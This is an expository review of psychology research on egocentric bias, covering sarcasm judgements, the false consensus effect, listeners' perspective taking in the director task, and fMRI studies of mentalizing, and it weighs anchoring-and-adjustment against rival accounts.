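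None of this tests the claim that adjustment takes time, and Röseler and colleagues' finding that time pressure had no effect on numerical anchoring gives some reason to doubt it. Deliens, Antoniou and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective-taking and frugal strategies*, tested the effect of time on judgements about sarcasm, using stories in French. They also suspected a flaw in the 2004 design. After an unhappy event, participants had to set aside their own view and also process a sarcastic reading, and people find sarcasm harder to process than sincerity. This difficulty might explain errors that Epley and his co-authors attributed to egocentric bias.

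But that objection does not explain the effect of hurry in the 2004 experiments. Hurried students expected others to see more sarcasm after unhappy events and less after happy ones. If time pressure simply made sarcasm harder to process, their answers should have shifted in the same direction in both cases.

Deliens and colleagues separated the two difficulties by varying what the friend knew. In one story, Anaïs takes a dull dance class and leaves her friend a message saying it was great. The friend knows nothing about the class, so participants should predict that she will take the message as sincere. In another, Anaïs has already written to her friend that her hotel is ugly and dirty, and then leaves a message calling it charming. The friend should recognize the sarcasm, as the participant does. If people start from their own interpretation, they should find the hotel story easier, because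 they don't need to adjust it.

Without a time limit, 76 students answered correctly about 64% of the time when the friend knew the background and 57% when she did not, a difference that was not significant. With a three-second limit, 70 other students scored about 68% and 47%, a significant difference. Deliens and colleagues concluded that people start from their own view and need time to move away from it.

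The comparison between the two groups supports this less clearly. They took part in separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to the time limit. The fall from 57% to 47%, in the stories where the friend did not know the background, was not significant. Accuracy did fall significantly, from about 92% to 82%, in the stories where Anaïs was sincere. The participant and the friend agree in those stories, so no adjustment is needed. Time pressure seems to make people worse at the task in general, and it is unclear how much it adds to egocentric bias.

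Some of the students' messages had a sarcastic tone of voice. The students predicted that the friend would hear sarcasm in these messages about equally often, and equally quickly, whether or not she knew the background. They seem to have relied on the tone and ignored what the friend knew. Participants in the 2004 experiments didn't have this cue because the messages had a flat tone, so the bias may be smaller in ordinary conversation, where people can usually hear the speaker's tone.

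If adjustment takes mental effort, tired or distracted people should also be more egocentric. Deliens and colleagues cite several studies in which people were worse at judging others' perspectives while doing another demanding task. But in 2015, Deliens and a different group of colleagues kept people awake for 24 hours and gave them a very similar sarcasm task. The sleep-deprived participants made no more egocentric errors than people who had slept, though they answered more slowly, which may have made up for their tiredness.

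## Guessing how many people agree: one's own answer as evidence

In the sarcasm experiments, what the students knew about Tom's evening had no bearing on how his friend would read the message. But your own opinion or choice is a small piece of evidence about how many people in your group share it. If you are a student who prefers brown bread to white, it is reasonable for that to raise your estimate of how many students do, to some extent.

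### The sandwich board

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a supermarket's film crew has recorded you praising the shop and asks you to let it use the film as an advertisement. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said what they would do themselves. Those who would sign the release thought 75.6% of their peers would sign, while those who would refuse thought 57.3% would sign. The estimates differed in the same direction in all four stories. Averaged across the stories, students who chose the first option thought 65.7% of their peers would choose it, while the other students thought 48.5% would.

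The researchers then gave 80 students a real choice, asking them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed expected 62% of their peers to do the same, while the 32 who refused expected 33%. Another 104 students, who only imagined the request, gave almost the same estimates.

The effect replicates well. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave the supermarket story to 7,205 people. Those who chose one option estimated that 69% of people would choose it, while those who chose the other estimated 43%. A story about a speeding fine, given to 7,827 people, produced a gap of nearly 24 percentage points.

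The name "false consensus effect" is a little misleading, because Ross and colleagues compared the estimates of people who made opposite choices with each other, not with the actual level of agreement. In a story about coursework, 80% of the students preferred writing a paper individually to writing one in a group. Those students thought that only 67% of their peers would agree with them, so they underestimated the support for their own view. Their answers still count towards the effect, because the students who preferred group papers estimated that only 46% would prefer individual ones. When two sets of people give different estimates, at least one must be wrong, but that does not mean that either has reasoned badly.

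### A sample of one

In 1989 Robyn Dawes argued that people who answer a question differently should also differ in their estimates of how common each answer is. Each person has one observation that those in the other group lack, their own answer, and a good reasoner uses it as evidence.

If you know nothing about a question, so that every share of agreement from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, your best estimate is 50%. If you then learn that one randomly chosen person agrees, high shares become more likely than low ones, since a random person is four times as likely to agree if the true share is 80% as if it is 20%. To apply Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, you weight each possible share *p* by the chance of a "yes" at that share, which is *p* itself. The new estimate is the average of *p* × *p*, which is 1/3, divided by the average of *p*, which is 1/2. This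 gives 2/3. A "no" would have given 1/3.

More generally, if *k* out of *n* people agree, the best estimate of overall agreement is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and your own answer counts the same as a stranger's. People who know only their own answer should therefore expect 67% agreement if they agree and 33% if they disagree, so the 33-point gap is not an error. The students in the sandwich board study estimated 62% and 33%.

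The justified gap shrinks quickly as people learn how others answered. Suppose you know how ten other people answered, and six of them agree. If you agree too, your estimate should be 8/13, or 62%. If you disagree, it should be 7/13, or 54%. The gap is 1/13, about 8 points, and it would be the same however the ten had answered.

General knowledge of a population works much like extra answers, so the 33-point figure applies only to people who start with no idea how common a view or habit is. Students see a good deal of each other's habits, which may be why Ross and colleagues found hardly any gap when they asked students how many others played tennis every week or watched a lot of television. The gaps were much larger for expectations about the future. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within ten years estimated that 63% of students expected the same, while those who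 did not expect it estimated 35%.

Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, makes the same point with two tourists choosing between two unfamiliar foods. A tourist who finds one food more appealing has some reason to think the other tourist will too. In Vanberg's model there are two equally likely states of the world, and each person's inclination matches the true state with probability *p*. Two people then share an inclination with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. By the same reasoning, each tourist has grounds to think that the other expects them both to choose the same food.

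### Does one's own answer count for more than a stranger's?

Dawes's argument does not rule out a real bias, since people may give their own answer too much weight. Krueger and Clement (1994) tested for this bias in three experiments, reported in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*.

In the first study, 122 undergraduates at Brown University read 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry". They said whether they agreed with each one and later estimated what percentage of adults would agree. Krueger and Clement compared these estimates with the percentages in the inventory's manual. People who give their own answers the right weight as evidence will still make errors, but those errors should not lean consistently towards their answers. The students' errors did lean that way, with an average correlation of 0.16 between their answers and their errors.

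Some of the students first read an explanation of the bias, including its direction, and were asked to bear it in mind. Some saw the true percentage after each estimate, some had both kinds of help and some had neither. Neither kind of help removed the bias. The correlation was 0.12 for students with no help, 0.15 after the explanation, 0.16 with feedback and 0.22 with both, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, feedback reduced the average error from about 22 points to about 19, because the students learned to avoid extreme figures.

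This result fits the adjustment account poorly. Someone who agrees with a statement and starts from 100% knows that the true figure must be lower, and these students had been told that they were likely to stop too high. Simmons and colleagues argue that people who know which direction to adjust should be able to use extra effort to move further from their anchor. The later failures to replicate the effect of warnings on numerical anchors also fit the account poorly.

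However, the experiment does not show that the students gave their own answers more weight than other people's. They were estimating the views of American adults, and students are not typical adults. For the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", the national figure was 47%, but 61% of the students in a later experiment agreed. A student who generalized sensibly to other students but forgot that older people might differ would make the same kind of error. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, a student's own answer justified a gap of about six points in the estimates, but the actual gaps were between 9 and 13 points.

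Krueger and Clement's second experiment compared the influence of one's own answer with that of a stranger's. Ninety-seven students gave their own answer to the statement about criticism and estimated how many people would agree. They then learned the answer of another person, supposedly drawn at random from a database, and made a final estimate. Students who agreed and saw a stranger disagree had the same evidence, one "yes" and one "no", as students who disagreed and saw a stranger agree, so the two groups' estimates should have been equal. The first group estimated 59% and the second 47%. Overall, a student's own answer moved the final estimate by 21 points and the stranger's by less than 10.

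The students also expected the stranger to be biased. They thought a stranger who agreed would estimate 66% and one who disagreed would estimate 48%. That gap was nearly as large as the one in their own estimates, but seeing the bias in someone else did not lead them to correct their own.

In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20. At the start, students who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would not. After imagining 20 people who had all agreed, the two groups were still 15 points apart, at 67% and 52%. Under Dawes's formula, both groups' estimates would be above 90% and only about four points apart.

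Another 97 students answered a similar question about an urn of red and blue chips. After drawing one blue chip, three quarters of them still thought that half the chips were blue, although the formula gives two thirds. Krueger and Clement concluded that people do not treat their own answer as a sample of one. Most people do not change their estimate after a single chip, so when their own answer moves their estimate of how many others agree by about the right amount, they probably reached that amount in some other way. Krueger and Clement suggested that the thought "most people are like me" comes to mind automatically.

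The urn results also suggest a less egocentric explanation for the gap that remained after 20 strangers, which is that people may simply make too little of information about others. After drawing 20 blue chips in a row, the students gave an average estimate of 84%, which the formula gives after about four chips. If people also treat 20 strangers as if they were four, the formula allows a gap of 1/7, or 14 points, close to the 15 that Krueger and Clement observed.

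### Paid estimates and real choices

In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2001) ran five sessions of 16 people each. Participants made simple choices, such as whether to take their payment at once or wait a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds they learned what four randomly selected participants had chosen. They then estimated the choices of the remaining eleven and earned money for accuracy. In all five sessions, participants gave their own choice less weight than another person's choice. They still gave it some weight, so they showed a consensus effect but not a false one.

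The title attributes the result to both information and money. In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) describe a follow-up with 128 students at the University of Bonn that at least partly separated the two. The students formed groups of four, and each started with €10 and chose whether to hold a lottery. Every lottery took €2 from each member of the group and gave €10 to one of them at random. Each student then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other groups had chosen a lottery, and earned €15 if the estimate was exactly right.

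One set of students saw how many people in their own group of four had chosen a lottery, so all the members had the same evidence. Those who had chosen the lottery had no reason to give higher estimates than those who had not. In seven of the nine groups where the members' choices differed, those who had chosen it gave lower estimates. Only one group showed a false consensus effect.

Another set saw only their own payoff, which contained the same information in a less obvious form. A student who ended up with €16, for example, could work out that the group had held exactly two lotteries. In all ten groups with mixed choices, those who had chosen a lottery now gave higher estimates. Most students apparently did not realize that they could learn anything about other people from their payoff.

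Payment alone did not remove the gap. In a third version, students first guessed, for a €5 reward, how many of the three others in their group had chosen a lottery. Of the 23 who had chosen one themselves, 21 expected at least two of the others to have done the same. Of the nine who had not, six expected at most one of the others to have chosen a lottery. Once the students had seen the real choices, their guesses no longer leaned towards their own choices. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that the false consensus effect comes from a failure to look for information, not from egocentrism.

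That conclusion does not fully explain Krueger and Clement's results, because their students saw the stranger's answer and still gave it less than half the weight of their own. But the strangers were invented and nobody earned money for accuracy, whereas the participants in Bonn learned about the real decisions of people in the same room. Neither team compared paid and unpaid estimates made with the same information, so it is unclear how much payment helped once people had it.

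The Bonn results also limit the anchoring account. When students could see what others had chosen, their estimates did not lean towards their own choice. They should have if people always start from their own choice and adjust too little. But Epley and colleagues proposed their model for cases where people have to work out another person's view, and the version in which students saw only their payoff is closer to that. The students who saw the group's choices may have started from those instead.

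### Projection without adjustment

Social projection is the tendency to expect others to be like oneself. According to Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020), people project when they take their own type as a sign that someone else probably shares it, which can be a rational inference or a mistake. People can project in either way without serial adjustment.

A simple averaging rule can produce the same estimates. Suppose that the students who read the four stories had a general impression that 59% of people would choose the first option, and averaged this with their own answer (100% or 0%), giving their own answer a weight of 17%. Those who chose the first option would then estimate 66%, and the others 49%, as they did. The adjustment account can also produce these figures, if the first group started at 100% and stopped adjusting at 66%, while the second started at 0% and stopped at 49%. The averages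 fit both accounts, and they would be the same whether or not the gap between the two groups was justified.

Ross and colleagues suggested other causes that do not involve adjustment. People spend time with others who resemble them, so the behaviour they see is a biased sample. People also fill in the missing details of a situation differently. Someone who imagines a friendly film crew will be willing to sign the release and expect others to sign, while someone who imagines a pushy one will refuse and expect refusals. In both cases the person's own answer and their estimate have a common cause, and neither is the starting point for the other.

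Recent research supports the idea that biased samples matter. *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 2021 experiment by Luzsa and Mayr in which people who saw news feeds that agreed with them overestimated public support for their views. It also covers a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira, in which lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites gave estimates of public opinion that leaned towards their own opinions. If such people know more about public opinion than most, their own views should count for less in their estimates, so this bias is harder to justify as reasoning from a sample of one.

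People's beliefs about what is popular could also influence their own choices. Krueger and Clement found only weak evidence of this. In the sandwich board scenario, 43% of students who first read about others agreeing to wear the sign said they would wear it, compared with 31% of those who made their own choice first, and the difference was not quite significant. Krueger and Clement also cite a 1985 study in which patients whose kidney transplants had succeeded estimated a higher success rate than patients whose transplants had failed. The patients did not choose their outcomes, so their own experience probably influenced their estimates.

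To tell adjustment from projection, researchers would need to hurry people, or compare their estimates with the range they find plausible, as Epley and colleagues did with sarcastic messages. None of these false consensus experiments did either. In the Bonn experiment, students who saw only their payoff, and leaned towards their own choice, spent an average of 59 seconds on the estimate and the screen before it, while those who saw the group's choices spent 77. This seems consistent with adjustment, but the second group also had more to read.

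## Following a speaker's instructions: does one's own view come first?

A person's estimate of how many others would agree does not show what came to mind first. Response times help only a little, since the slower answers in the sarcasm experiments may just have been to harder questions. Psychologists who study conversation can follow a judgement as it forms by tracking a listener's gaze. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so their gaze shows which objects they consider, and when.

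*The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication* (Heller and Brown-Schmidt, 2023) traces the idea that listeners start from their own view to findings in judgement research that people rely on whatever comes to mind easily. In the 1990s some psychologists proposed that speakers use their own perspective as a rough guide to what both people know, and consider shared knowledge only if communication fails.

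### The hidden candle

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested listeners with what psychologists now call the director task. Each of 20 participants sat facing a "director" across an upright grid of 16 slots. The director, a research assistant whom the participants took for another volunteer, told them which objects to move. Some slots were hidden from the director. The participants knew this, and had swapped roles with the director for a practice round.

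In one grid, the participant could see three candles, but the director could see only the two larger ones. When the director asked for "the small candle", this had to mean the smaller of those two, but the participant could also see an even smaller one. In a control version, a toy monkey replaced the candle in the slot hidden from the director. Each participant worked through 12 grids, and in half of them the hidden slot held a rival, an object that fitted the instruction from the participant's side.

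Participants looked at the hidden slot an average of 1.01 times, for a total of 420 milliseconds, when it held a rival, and 0.65 times, for a total of 178 milliseconds, when it held an unrelated object. Their first look at a hidden rival came 584 milliseconds before their first look at the correct object. They also took longer to settle on the correct object, by a median of 0.7 seconds. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of the trials with a rival. In about a quarter of these cases they corrected themselves, and in the rest they picked it up and moved it. Nobody reached for the hidden object when it was unrelated.

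In a second experiment, 40 other participants put the objects in the hidden slots themselves, so they could hardly have forgotten what the director could not see. They still reached for the hidden competing object in 20% of trials.

Keysar and his co-authors concluded that listeners sometimes interpret an instruction from their own point of view, then use their knowledge of what the speaker can see to correct mistakes. The early looks would come from the listener's own interpretation, the delay from the correction, and the wrong reaches from corrections that came too late or not at all. Barr, in *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking*, calls this theory perspective adjustment and describes it as a form of anchoring and adjustment. People can adjust a number by degrees, but a listener either switches to the correct candle or does not. The task can therefore test whether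 one's own view comes first, but not whether people stop adjusting at the edge of a plausible range.

Keysar and colleagues also used "egocentric" in a weaker sense than the theory needs, applying it to any listener who considers an object that the speaker cannot see, even if the listener considers it less than a shared one. They acknowledged that their results could not show whether listeners ignore the speaker's view at first or take partial account of it. In the five seconds before the instruction, participants in the second experiment had already looked more at shared objects than at hidden ones, which suggests that they had the speaker's view in mind.

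### What the rival accounts predict

On the anchoring account, listeners first interpret the words without considering what the speaker can see. A candle hidden from the speaker should therefore attract as many early looks as one that both people can see, and a difference should appear only once listeners begin to correct for the speaker's view.

Under simultaneous weighting, listeners weigh both perspectives from the start, which applies weighted integration to what two people can see. A candle hidden from the speaker should attract fewer looks from the beginning than one both people can see, but more than an unrelated object such as a toy monkey.

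According to a third account, contamination, people can consider the other person's view from the start but never fully remove the influence of their own knowledge on the judgement. Listeners might favour shared objects before the instruction, but hearing "candle" would still draw them as strongly towards a candle hidden from the speaker as towards a shared one.

Keysar and colleagues compared hidden rivals with hidden objects that did not fit the instruction. Their experiments included no shared rivals, so the results fit all three accounts. Critics also pointed out that the hidden object was always the best match for the words. The hidden candle, for example, was the smallest of the three. In a later study, where the hidden and shared objects matched equally well, 65% of listeners asked at least once which one the director meant, although it could only have been the shared one. Asian participants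 did not show this pattern.

In 2003 Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell published an experiment with the missing comparison. A director told listeners to place coloured shapes, after the two had established in conversation which shapes they both had. When the director mentioned a red triangle, the listener could sometimes see a second one, which was either shared or known only to the listener. From the earliest moments, listeners looked more at the shared triangle the director meant than at a private one. Aparna Nadig and Julie Sedivy had reported similar results with five- and six-year-olds in 2002. Both findings count against the claim that listeners begin with only their own view.

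### A formula for weighing two perspectives

Heller, Parisien and Stevenson turned simultaneous weighting into a probabilistic model in 2016. A listener who hears a description gives each object a score, and the probability that the speaker means an object is proportional to its score:

score = (1 − α) × P(words | object, speaker's view) × P(object | speaker's view) + α × P(words | object, listener's view) × P(object | listener's view)

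The weight α is how much the listener relies on their own view, from 0 (only the speaker's view) to 1 (only their own). P(words | object, view) is the chance that someone with that view would use these words for the object, and P(object | view) is the chance that they would mention the object at all.

*Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication* (Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller, 2020) applied the model to a game in which 76 pairs of people took turns telling each other which picture to click. Suppose both players can see a big banana, a small banana and a big balloon, and only the listener can also see a small balloon. The speaker begins, "Click on the big…". Speakers almost always mentioned an object's size when there was another object of the same kind in a different size (probability 0.98), and seldom did otherwise (about 0.20). The speaker sees only one balloon, so from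 the speaker's view "big" is more likely to mean the banana. From the listener's view, the big banana and the big balloon fit equally well.

Ryskin and colleagues gave every visible object a probability of 0.136 of being mentioned. With α = 0.27, the value that best fitted the listeners' eye movements, the scores are:

- big banana: 0.73 × 0.98 × 0.136 + 0.27 × 0.98 × 0.136 = 0.133
- big balloon: 0.73 × 0.20 × 0.136 + 0.27 × 0.98 × 0.136 = 0.056

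The listener should think the banana about 2.4 times as likely as the balloon, or 70% likely if these are the only two candidates. The ratio would be about five to one with α = 0 and one to one with α = 1.

The same approach works for speaking. Speakers mentioned size 98% of the time when both players could see two objects of different sizes, and 8% of the time when there was only one object of that kind. When only the speaker could see the second object, they mentioned size 66% of the time. The weight on the speaker's own view is therefore (0.66 − 0.08) / (0.98 − 0.08), or 0.64. People seem to have relied more on their own view when speaking than when listening, though Ryskin and her co-authors estimated the two weights in different ways and treat the comparison with caution. Both weights fell during the session, from 0.73 to 0.57 for speaking and from 0.43 to 0.20 for listening.

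A weight between 0 and 1 does not show that both perspectives act at the same time. Ryskin and colleagues fitted the listening weight to all looks over about a second, from just after "big" began until well into the noun. A listener who started from their own view and corrected it halfway through would also produce an intermediate weight. To distinguish simultaneous weighting from anchoring, researchers have to look at how gaze changes within that second.

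### Buckets and buckles

Barr did this in three experiments published in 2008. Listeners saw four pictures and heard an instruction such as "Click on the bucket". The fourth picture was either a buckle, whose name starts with the same sound, or an unrelated object such as a stepladder. The listeners believed that the speaker could see this picture in some trials and only a blank box in others.

Listeners took account of the speaker's view before they heard the word. The chance that they were looking at the fourth picture was about 0.20 when they thought the speaker could see it and 0.05 when they did not. If they had combined this expectation with the sound of the word, the buckle should have distracted them much less when it was hidden. If the start of "bucket" fits a bucket or a buckle ten times as well as it fits the other pictures, then by a rough calculation with Bayes's rule, the buckle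 should attract about three times as many extra looks, compared with a stepladder, when it is shared as when it is hidden. But the extra looks were about equally common in both cases.

Listeners can use other kinds of information to limit this distraction. In one of the experiments, some people heard "Empty the bucket" instead of "Click on the bucket". A buckle can't be emptied, and it attracted fewer extra looks from these listeners.

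Barr calls this pattern anticipation without integration. Listeners use what they know about the speaker to guess what will come next, but this knowledge does not affect how they recognize the word. The pattern is a form of contamination, because listeners' private knowledge influences them while they process the word, whatever they were expecting. Barr also rejects the claim in the 2000 paper, which Barr co-wrote, that one's own view comes first, because listeners favour shared objects before the speaker says anything.

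This distinction changes how to interpret the triangle experiment. Hanna and her co-authors compared looks at the correct triangle with looks at a private rival, but listeners may already have favoured the shared triangle before they heard "red triangle". Barr used estimates from the published graphs to compare how much more a red triangle distracted listeners than a green one did, when the red triangle was shared and when it was private. There was no visible difference until about 600 milliseconds after the description began. Listeners then stopped considering the private triangle but kept considering the shared one, because the description never ruled it out. The comparison is visual and has no statistical test, so it is suggestive at best.

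Supporters of simultaneous weighting have objected that Barr's listeners heard recordings instead of talking to a live partner, so they may not have had a proper sense of what they shared with the speaker. But the listeners looked at shared objects three or four times as often as hidden ones before they heard the word. A lack of interaction would not explain why they used information about what was shared before the word but not after it.

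The late difference between the triangles is also consistent with a limited kind of adjustment. Listeners may automatically think of an object that matches a word, then rule it out because the speaker doesn't know about it. This adjustment would start from an automatic response to a word, not from the listener's whole view of the situation.

### Knowing where the violin is

Contamination resembles the curse of knowledge. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which adults read that Vicki put her violin in a blue container and left the room, and that someone then moved it. One group learned that the violin was now in a red container, while another learned only that it was in a different container. Both groups should have expected Vicki to look in the blue container, but those who knew about the red one thought this less likely than the others did.

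Susan Birch and Paul Bloom's original 2007 study probably overestimated the bias. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven experiments with large samples to estimate its size. The effect was in the same direction as in the original study but less than half as large. The original study would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found the bias reliably in three further experiments, with 283, 281 and 744 participants.

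The bias therefore seems real but small in adults. This fits contamination, since a little of what people know may always leak into their judgements. It also fits adjustment that stops slightly too soon, and simultaneous weighting that gives one's own view little weight. The experiments recorded only people's final estimates, so they cannot distinguish between these accounts.

### When two views conflict

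In the director task, the listener knows everything the director knows and a little more. People's views can also conflict, as when two people hold different opinions. Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025) created such conflicts in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* by changing the display while the speaker was looking away.

The researchers relied on the way people use size words. If a screen shows a large bone, a small bone and several unrelated objects, a listener who hears "the large…" can look at the large bone before hearing the noun, because speakers don't need to mention the size of an object that is the only one of its kind. If there are also two envelopes of different sizes, the listener has to wait for the noun. In the experiment, the speaker planned a description while looking at the screen and then turned away. One object then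 changed, and the listener knew that the speaker had not seen the change. The researchers could therefore vary how many such pairs the speaker had seen independently of how many the listener saw.

If listeners start from their own view, they should be quick whenever they see a single pair, regardless of what the speaker saw. If they weigh both views at once, they should respond at an intermediate speed when only one of the two people sees a single pair. The table shows the average time, in milliseconds, that the 32 listeners in each experiment took to choose the correct object.

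| Who saw a single size pair | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,074 | 963 |
| Speaker only | 1,234 | 1,075 |
| Listener only | 1,222 | 1,088 |
| Neither | 1,109 | 1,034 |

Listeners were fastest when both people had seen a single pair and slowest when only one had. None of the accounts predicts that they would be slower in that case than when neither view helped. In the first experiment, this may have been because listeners had to remember the old display only when the two views differed. In the other trials, the object changed before the speaker looked at the screen. In the second experiment, the speaker never saw the change, so listeners had an old display to remember in every trial. The slowdown was smaller but still statistically significant. The eye movements in the second experiment agreed with the response times. While they heard the size word, listeners came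 to favour the correct object only when both views contained a single pair.

Barr and colleagues suggest two explanations. Listeners may notice that the two views lead to different guesses and wait for more words before committing. Or they may be able to use only one view at a time, as with an ambiguous picture that people can see in two ways but not both at once, and need time to switch. Switching resembles adjustment, but if listeners always began with their own view, those who saw a single pair should have looked at the correct object early even when the speaker had seen two, and they did not. The speakers were research assistants, and Barr and colleagues recommend repeating the experiments with speakers who don't know the purpose of the work.

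### Perspective taking or attention?

All these studies assume that listeners look at an object because they think the speaker may mean it. But listeners may also look at a hidden candle just because it resembles the object the speaker mentioned. In earlier research, people who heard the word "lock" also looked at a key, though presumably nobody thought that "lock" meant the key.

Sikos, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *What do you know?*, used electrical recordings of the brain to separate the two possibilities. When a phrase could refer to either of two things, the recordings show a distinctive negative shift, starting 300 to 400 milliseconds after the ambiguous word. Participants saw four cartoon animals, one of them hidden from the speaker, and heard instructions such as "Click on the brontosaurus with the boots". The shift appeared when both people could see a second brontosaurus,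 which carried a purse, but there was no sign of it when only the listener could see that brontosaurus.

Sikos and his co-authors concluded that listeners did not consider the hidden animal a candidate, and that some of the looks in eye-tracking studies may come from distraction. This would weaken the main evidence for an egocentric anchor. But the absence of a brain signal is weaker evidence than its presence, and distraction does not easily explain why listeners in the original task picked up and moved the hidden object in 15% to 17% of trials. In a 2003 study, Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Barr hid the rival object in a bag so that its appearance could not attract attention, and the error rate was still about 20%.

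Some looks at hidden objects may come from careful reasoning about what the speaker knows, rather than from ignoring it. If the only cup that both people can see is blue, a director who asks for "the blue cup" has mentioned its colour for no obvious reason. A listener who can also see a red cup hidden from the director might infer that the director knows about it. Paula Rubio-Fernández found in 2017 that listeners do make this inference.

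People make similar mistakes when a task doesn't involve another person's view. In some versions of the director task, participants follow a rule such as "do not select items in front of a barrier" instead of considering what a director can see. According to Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, participants make errors with either instruction, but usually more when they have to consider the director. Some other tasks have shown no difference, or better performance when participants considered a person.

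Samuel and colleagues asked people to judge the colour of a disc as seen through a blue filter. When participants could see the filtered disc, knowing its true colour did not affect their answers. When they could not see it, their answers leaned towards the true colour, but this bias disappeared if they had to imagine how the disc looked to another person. Samuel and colleagues use "egocentric" for any intrusion of a person's own knowledge, even when nobody else is involved. Such a bias could add to errors about other people's views even if people do not start from an egocentric anchor.

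## Judging another person's preferences in a brain scanner: Tamir and Mitchell

Eye movements can show which candle a listener considers first, but they don't help when someone guesses whether a stranger enjoys camping. In *Neural correlates of anchoring-and-adjustment during mentalizing* (2010), the psychologists Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell looked for signs of adjustment in the brain instead. Mentalizing means inferring another person's thoughts, feelings or preferences.

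Tamir and Mitchell studied the medial prefrontal cortex (MPFC), the inner surface of the front of the brain, which is active when people think about themselves and when they think about others. Some psychologists took this overlap as a sign that people use their own minds to understand other people's. Tamir and Mitchell reasoned that if people start from their own answer and adjust away from it in steps, the MPFC should be more active the further they have to adjust.

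### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells. When cells in part of the brain become more active, extra blood flows there and brings more oxygen than they use. The scanner can detect this because blood's magnetic properties change when it gives up oxygen. The signal peaks roughly five seconds after the cells become active, so it is a poor guide to the order of events within a single judgement. Researchers divide the image into small blocks called voxels, usually a few millimetres across.

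To test whether the signal rises with some quantity, researchers assign each trial a value for that quantity and estimate, for each voxel in each person, how much the signal changes when the value goes up by one. They then test whether the average of these slopes across people is above zero. A positive average doesn't show that the brain region calculates the quantity, because the region could be responding to something else that rises with it.

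### Sixty-four people and a stranger

Tamir and Mitchell pooled four sets of scans, with 64 participants in total. The participants answered the same preference questions for themselves and for a stranger, on a four-point scale. For each trial, Tamir and Mitchell calculated the self–other discrepancy, which is the absolute difference between a participant's two answers to a question and ranges from 0 to 3.

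When participants judged the stranger, activity rose with discrepancy in a cluster of 679 voxels in the MPFC. The strongest voxel had a T value of 4.56, so the average slope there was about four and a half times its standard error. With 64 people, that makes the average slope roughly 0.57 times the typical variation between people (4.56/√64). The true effect is probably smaller, because the strongest of many voxels is likely to be strong partly by chance.

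When participants judged themselves, activity did not rise significantly with discrepancy. This makes some simple explanations less likely. For example, if confusing wording made people answer a question inconsistently and also raised MPFC activity, the extra activity should have appeared in both kinds of judgement. But finding one significant slope and one non-significant slope is weak evidence that the two differ. Only a direct comparison of the slopes can establish that.

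Tamir and Mitchell also examined smaller areas within the MPFC. In two areas in its upper (dorsal) part, activity rose linearly as the discrepancy increased from 0 to 3, as serial adjustment would predict. In an area in the lower (ventral) part, activity differed only between trials with no discrepancy and trials with any. That pattern would fit a process that responds to whether the stranger differs from oneself, but not to how much.

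The largest discrepancies probably contribute least to the linear trend. Of the 16 possible pairs of answers on a four-point scale, six differ by 1 and only two differ by 3. Large discrepancies are even rarer if people tend to expect others to be like themselves.

### From a rising signal to adjustment in steps

Tamir and Mitchell concluded that people start from their own preferences and adjust serially away from them. This follows from a rising signal only if the extra activity comes from the discrepancy itself, the activity reflects a changing estimate, the estimate changes in steps, and it starts at the person's own answer.

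The extra activity could come from something that tends to accompany discrepancy, such as uncertainty. Participants may have been least sure about the stranger on the questions where they gave the stranger a different answer from their own. The self-judgements don't rule this out, since participants could be sure of their own tastes and unsure of the stranger's on the same question. There is some reason to take this seriously, because *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty* links dorsal MPFC activity to people's estimates of how uncertain someone else is.

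Extreme answers are another possible explanation. A discrepancy of 3 is possible only when one answer is 1 and the other is 4, the two ends of the scale. If all 16 pairs of answers were equally common, the answer for the stranger would be 1 or 4 in half of the trials with no discrepancy, a third of those with a discrepancy of 1, half of those with 2 and all of those with 3. Extreme answers could therefore raise activity at a discrepancy of 3, but they would not by themselves produce a steady rise from 0 to 3.

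Even if the activity does depend on discrepancy, people may not be moving an estimate at all. With weighted integration, a guess about the stranger would be:

estimate = *w* × own answer + (1 − *w*) × answer the clues suggest

The weight *w* is how much the person relies on their own answer. Subtracting the own answer from both sides gives the discrepancy:

discrepancy = (1 − *w*) × difference between the clues and the own answer

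Suppose your own answer is 1, the clues point to 4, and *w*, the weight on your own answer, is one third. Your estimate is 3 and the discrepancy is 2. If the clues had pointed to 2.5, your estimate would have been 2 and the discrepancy 1. The discrepancy is proportional to the conflict between your own answer and the clues, so a brain region that responds to this conflict would become steadily more active as discrepancy grows, even if you made a single calculation rather than adjusting in steps. Simultaneous weighting, the rival account of how listeners follow instructions, also allows this pattern.

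The scans give no evidence of separate steps either. A single large adjustment might produce more activity than a single small one, and the signal is too slow to distinguish one three-point adjustment from three one-point adjustments.

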